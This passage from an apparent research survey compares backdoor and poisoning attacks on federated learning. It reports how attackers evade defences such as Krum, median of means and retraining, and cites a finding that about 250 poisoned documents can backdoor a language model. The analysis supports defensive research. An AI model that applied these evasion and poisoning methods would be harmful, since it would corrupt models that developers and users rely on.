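However, the pattern comes from comparing different attacks, and none of them tried to evade this score. Only two of the nine limited their embeddings for stealth, and the limits were loose. One allowed a poisoned embedding to be as large as the largest clean one, so a detector that flagged the most extreme 1% would easily find an embedding at that limit. The tests don't show how much damage an attacker would give up by accepting a tighter limit.

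A backdoor could succeed without lowering main-task accuracy. On a dataset of web images, an attack called LMP succeeded on 99.97% of triggered inputs and left main-task accuracy at 78.7%, compared with 78.4% without an attack. VILLAIN, the attack that did the most visible damage, cut main-task accuracy from 62.9% to 12.4% on a dataset of human movements and almost never succeeded.

Looking unusual also hurts an attacker only if the defender acts on it. Zhao and colleagues tested eight existing defences, and none reliably stopped the attacks while keeping the model accurate. On a dataset of vehicles, one defence cut average attack success from 73.7% to 29.0% but also cut main-task accuracy from 83.7% to 62.5%. Removing a suspected partner is also difficult, because the model needs every partner's data to make a prediction.

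### Attacking only some of the time

An attacker can also try to hide by sending poisoned updates less often. *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a system that looks for crimes and accidents in surveillance video. One of the four clients was malicious and held 38% of the clients' videos. It knew the model and training settings but had no access to the other clients' data. The backdoor made the model label incidents in poorly lit videos as normal, so the attacker didn't have to add a trigger to the scene.

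The experiments compared intermittent attacks with continuous ones under plain averaging and under FedProx, a training method that discourages clients' models from moving far from the shared model. The table gives averages over five versions of each attack. The last column counts the rounds after the attack in which backdoor accuracy was at least 25%.

| Training method | Attack | Loss of main-task accuracy (points) | Peak backdoor accuracy (%) | Later rounds at 25% or more |
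|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Intermittent | 1.7 | 56.7 | 336 |
| Plain average | Continuous | 7.5 | 77.1 | 301 |
| FedProx | Intermittent | 1.0 | 54.2 | 308 |
| FedProx | Continuous | 4.2 | 72.6 | 316 |

The intermittent attacker gave up about 20 points of peak backdoor accuracy, but kept the loss of main-task accuracy small enough to be hidden by normal fluctuations of two to three points from round to round. This trade-off applies only when the operator monitors accuracy. Kaur and colleagues didn't test a defence that examines updates. Such a defence might have detected a single client with so much of the data.

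The paper also argues that intermittent attacks last longer. Under plain averaging, backdoor accuracy took an average of 120 rounds to settle below 25% after an intermittent attack and 82 after a continuous one. But under FedProx, the continuous attack lasted longer, at 136 rounds compared with 119 for the intermittent one.

The number of later rounds with backdoor accuracy of 25% or more was also similar for every kind of attack. Backdoor accuracy in this study is the share of poorly lit incidents that the model labels as normal, and even an unattacked model would mislabel some of those. Part of the apparent persistence could therefore be ordinary error, and a comparison with an unattacked model would show how much.

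### Attackers who optimise against the defence

The attacker that Fenaux and colleagues used against Multi-Metrics saw every honest update in advance and had a much better chance of evading detection. They also tested this attacker on other defences, looking for the strongest update each one would accept. The data were CIFAR-10, split evenly among 20 clients.

The table gives results for a backdoor triggered by a small pattern in the image. Median of means puts clients into random groups, averages the updates in each group and takes the median of the averages. The last two columns show what happened when the server retrained the finished model on 2,000 clean images.

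| Rule on the server | Hostile clients | Main-task accuracy (%) | Backdoor accuracy (%) | Main-task accuracy after retraining (%) | Backdoor accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 83.0 | 99.6 | 79.0 | 87.5 |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 87.9 | 90.5 | 84.2 | 17.3 |
| Krum | 1 | 80.2 | 96.9 | 76.2 | 11.7 |
| Median of means | 1 | 84.3 | 5.9 | 78.7 | 4.8 |
| Median of means | 2 | 83.5 | 99.8 | 79.1 | 84.7 |
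| Norm bounding | 8 | 86.3 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Krum | 8 | 79.9 | 100.0 | 76.0 | 36.3 |

Before retraining, attackers gave up very little for stealth. With one hostile client, backdoor accuracy was less than three points lower under Krum than under plain averaging. Median of means stopped one hostile client but not two.

Adapting to Krum could also improve main-task accuracy, so an operator who judged the system by that measure would have preferred the poisoned model. When an attacker used the same trigger without adapting, Krum rejected the poisoned updates and main-task accuracy was only 69.7%, because each round used just one honest client's update. The adapted update contained a large part of the honest average, so it carried information from many clients.

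Few real attackers would see every honest update in advance. *Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) tested an attacker without that advantage. The attacker knew that the server used Krum or Multi-Krum, and estimated honest updates by training clean models on its own data. The server drew 10 of 100 clients each round, and three of the ten were malicious. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 after 100 rounds.

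| Attack | Main-task accuracy, Krum (%) | Backdoor accuracy, Krum (%) | Main-task accuracy, Multi-Krum (%) | Backdoor accuracy, Multi-Krum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged updates, no disguise | 84.0 | 7.9 | 94.4 | 5.4 |
| Constrain-and-scale | 71.3 | 76.0 | 93.0 | 99.5 |
| New attack | 91.8 | 100 | 93.1 | 99.7 |

Against Krum, the new attack beat constrain-and-scale on both measures, and its only clear drawback was that it took 29% more computing time. Krum picked a malicious update in 29 rounds under the new attack and in nine under constrain-and-scale. Against Multi-Krum, constrain-and-scale already worked almost perfectly, so better evasion added little.

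When Subramanian and colleagues removed the steps that pull the update towards honest-looking ones, average backdoor accuracy over the 100 rounds fell from 88.1% to 81.6%. Stealth strengthened this attack because an update has no effect unless Krum selects it. Training for the backdoor and stealth at the same time also worked less well than planting the backdoor first, and reduced average main-task accuracy from 85.6% to 78.7%. As with AutoAdapt, some of the apparent conflict between damage and stealth came from how the attacker trained.

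The paper gives no result for Krum without an attack, so it is unknown how much the attack lowers main-task accuracy. The final accuracy of 91.8% is also well above the average of 85.6% over all rounds, which suggests that the last round makes the attack look better than it usually was. The network has only about 270,000 parameters. Networks of that size usually reach about 92% on CIFAR-10 even when trained on all the data in one place, so the figures of 93% and 94% are surprisingly high.

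### Retraining to remove what the filter misses

The retraining results come from the defence that Fenaux and colleagues propose, which combines a filter with retraining to remove backdoors from the finished model. When the filter is Krum, they call the combination Krum+. The retraining repeatedly raises and lowers the step size to dislodge the backdoor, and limits the size of each gradient so that the model doesn't collapse.

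Let $\delta$ be the distance between the average honest update and the average poisoned one. The argument is that the filter stops any attack with $\delta$ above some value $\delta_1$, while retraining erases any backdoor with $\delta$ below some value $\delta_2$. An attack can then succeed only if

$$\delta_2 \le \delta \le \delta_1$$

If $\delta_2$ is larger than $\delta_1$, no such attack exists. FLAME and DeepSight use the same reasoning, but with noise or a length limit instead of retraining.

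The argument assumes that only the size of the update matters. Backdoors with updates of the same size could differ greatly in how well they survive retraining, just as the pasta backdoors needed updates of very different lengths. The paper doesn't measure $\delta_1$ or $\delta_2$, so the evidence for Krum+ is experimental.

In those experiments, Krum+ kept backdoor accuracy below 50% in all eight combinations of trigger and number of attackers, while retraining without a filter did so in only one. Krum+ also worked on unevenly distributed data and on MNIST. But 50% is a high threshold. With eight hostile clients, one backdoor still worked 36% of the time, which could be enough for an attacker who can try more than once.

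The defense also reduces main-task accuracy. Retraining on 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training data, lowered it by up to four points, and retraining on 500 lowered it by 10 to 18 points. Krum lowers accuracy too, so with 2,000 images the final models were 7 to 12 points less accurate than undefended models under attack.

Fenaux and colleagues argue that their attacker had already adapted to Krum+, because it sent the largest deviation Krum would accept and larger deviations should be harder to erase. They also tried a published attack designed to survive this kind of retraining, with eight hostile clients and no filter. Retraining cut its backdoor accuracy from 95.5% to 35.7%. They don't report the natural test of the combination, an attacker who evades Krum and prepares the backdoor for retraining at the same time.

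### How honest clients train

An attack's success also depends on training settings unrelated to filtering. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* reviewed 15 papers on backdoor attacks and found that the papers gave little justification for their choice of honest clients' training settings. In the original tests of one attack, A3FL, the honest clients' step size dropped sharply just as the attack began. With a constant, larger step size, backdoor accuracy after the attack fell by about 42% and the backdoor disappeared much sooner, although main-task accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%.

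The study's own tests used CIFAR-10, with data split unevenly across clients. The attacker controlled 10 of 100 clients for 200 rounds. The server drew 10 clients per round and combined their updates by plain averaging. The attacker knew the honest clients' settings and could change its own step size in response, but it couldn't see their updates. Raising the honest clients' step size from 0.05 to 0.5 reduced the highest backdoor accuracy the attacker could reach by 4 points for A3FL and by 32, 41 and 52 points for three other attacks.

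A simple calculation shows part of the reason. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious, honest and malicious gradients have equal length and point in opposite directions, and the attacker's step size is $\beta$ times the honest one, $\eta$. The attacker wins the round if

$$\alpha\beta\eta > (1-\alpha)\,\eta$$

With 10% of clients malicious, $\beta$ has to be above 9. If honest clients take larger steps, the attacker must too, and very large steps can make training break down. For two of the attacks, the model collapsed at some of the highest settings, and both the backdoor and the main task failed.

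However, the honest step size cancels out of the inequality, so an attacker who could keep up with it would lose nothing. The study's other explanation is that larger steps help a model learn general patterns, which makes it less likely to memorise a trigger.

Honest clients can't raise the step size indefinitely either, because their own task would suffer. A step size of 0.2 gave about the same main-task accuracy as 0.05 and made the model noticeably harder to backdoor. In the study, tuning several settings together reduced A3FL's backdoor accuracy by up to 20.9 points and the time its backdoor lasted by up to 98.6%, while main-task accuracy fell by 2.9 points. Experiments with poorly chosen settings for honest clients can therefore make attacks look easier than they are.

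### Stealth in untargeted poisoning

In their benchmark of untargeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues found that stealthy attacks were not consistently less damaging. On MNIST, the most damaging attacks included the $\mu + z\sigma$ attack and Min-Sum, which both hide among honest updates. On CIFAR-10, they included two undisguised attacks, sending random noise and reversing the sign of the update. If stealth always weakened an attack, the undisguised attacks should have done the most damage on both datasets, at least under defences that let them through.

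Stealth did require more information. An attacker can send noise or reverse its own update without knowing anything about the other clients. Min-Sum requires their updates or a good estimate of them, and for some attacks the attacker must also know the server's rule.

### How many documents a language model needs

An attacker targeting centralised training may have no clients to control and can only plant documents in the training data. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack was unreliable with 100 documents.

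The larger models did not need more poisoned documents, even though they trained on far more clean text. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of the training text, compared with about 0.0035% for the smallest. The poisoned share of the data was therefore a poor guide to the attacker's effort in this case. Federated averaging works differently, since each extra honest client directly dilutes the attacker's update.

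The attacker in this study only had to get text into the training data and didn't need to see the rest of the data. But the experiment didn't measure what an attacker would have to give up to evade a filter. The poisoned documents contained random text, which a basic quality check could probably find.

If a filter catches a share $q$ of poisoned documents, the attacker needs to plant about

$$\frac{250}{1-q}$$

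to get 250 through. A filter that catches 90% raises the number to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. This assumes that the filter catches each document independently. In practice, documents made in the same way would tend to pass or fail together, so an attacker who found one that passed might need few extra copies. A more useful backdoor than gibberish might also need more documents, and the result may not hold for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

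### Comparing the results

The table summarises what attackers gave up in each study.

| Study | Attacker's share | Attacker's knowledge | Form of adaptation | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1 to 4 of 10 clients | Its own clients | Fewer clients or less poison | Most of its backdoor accuracy |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1 of 2 to 16 partners | Usually some labelled examples | None against the detection score | Effective attacks were easy to detect |
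| Kaur and colleagues | 1 of 4 clients | Model and training settings | Intermittent attacks | 18 to 20 points of peak backdoor accuracy |
| Fenaux and colleagues | 1 or 2 of 20 clients | Defence and all honest updates | Optimised against each rule | 3 points against Krum, or one extra client against median of means |
| Subramanian and colleagues | 3 of 10 clients per round | Server's rule | Optimised against Krum | 29% more computing time |
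| *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance* | 10 of 100 clients | Honest training settings | Adjusted its own step size | 4 to 52 points when honest clients took larger steps |
| Anthropic and partners | 250 documents | Not needed | None | Not measured |

The choice of attacker explains much of the disagreement. The studies that found that adapting greatly reduced the damage mostly used attackers who weakened the same attack or made no attempt to evade the detector. In the studies that found a small reduction, attackers searched for an update that the defence would accept. This difference partly reflects who ran the tests. Chen and colleagues were defending their own method and tried only simple ways around it, while Subramanian and colleagues were promoting an attack and compared it with just two others. Fenaux and colleagues presented both an attack and a defence, and attacked the older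 defences more thoroughly than their own.

However, the tests in which attackers adapted easily mainly involved Krum and other older rules. Krum is especially easy to attack because an attacker whose update is selected controls the whole round, so having eight clients instead of one makes little difference. A rule that averages many updates dilutes a lone attacker's influence, even if its update is perfectly disguised. The results for Krum therefore don't show that evading FedGraph or MESAS would be easy. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that their approach would also defeat MESAS, but they couldn't test this because its code isn't public.

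An attack's success also depends on the dataset. In the tests of vertical federated learning, one attack succeeded on 99% of triggered inputs on one dataset and 7% on another. Most of these papers rely on CIFAR-10, and results on that dataset alone could easily have made the attack look either effective or ineffective.

A better measurement would apply the earlier definition of the dilemma to accuracy instead of loss. Let $B(\tau)$ be the highest backdoor accuracy an attacker can achieve when its metric has to stay below a limit $\tau$ and main-task accuracy may fall only by a fixed amount. If $B_0$ is the highest backdoor accuracy with no limit on the metric, the price of stealth is

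$$C(\tau) = B_0 - B(\tau)$$

Plotting this for many values of $\tau$, next to the share of honest clients that each limit would reject, would show what attackers and defenders each give up. The share of hostile clients has to stay fixed along each curve because it can change the result greatly. Against median of means, adaptation lowered backdoor accuracy by 94 points with one hostile client and hardly at all with two, so a test of either case alone would have been misleading.

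Tests can only give an upper bound on how much attackers lose by adapting, because a better attack might achieve more within the same limit. Measuring the loss also requires results from an unattacked model, and averages over several rounds and repeated runs. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, attack success fell from 100% to 0% within two passes over the data and returned to 100% two passes later, so the result depended on when training stopped.

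None of these studies reports a full curve of this kind. Chen and colleagues come closest. They tested four attacker shares and four levels of poison, but did not look for the best attack at each level of detection. Krauß and Dmitrienko's adaptive tests of MESAS had a similar gap.
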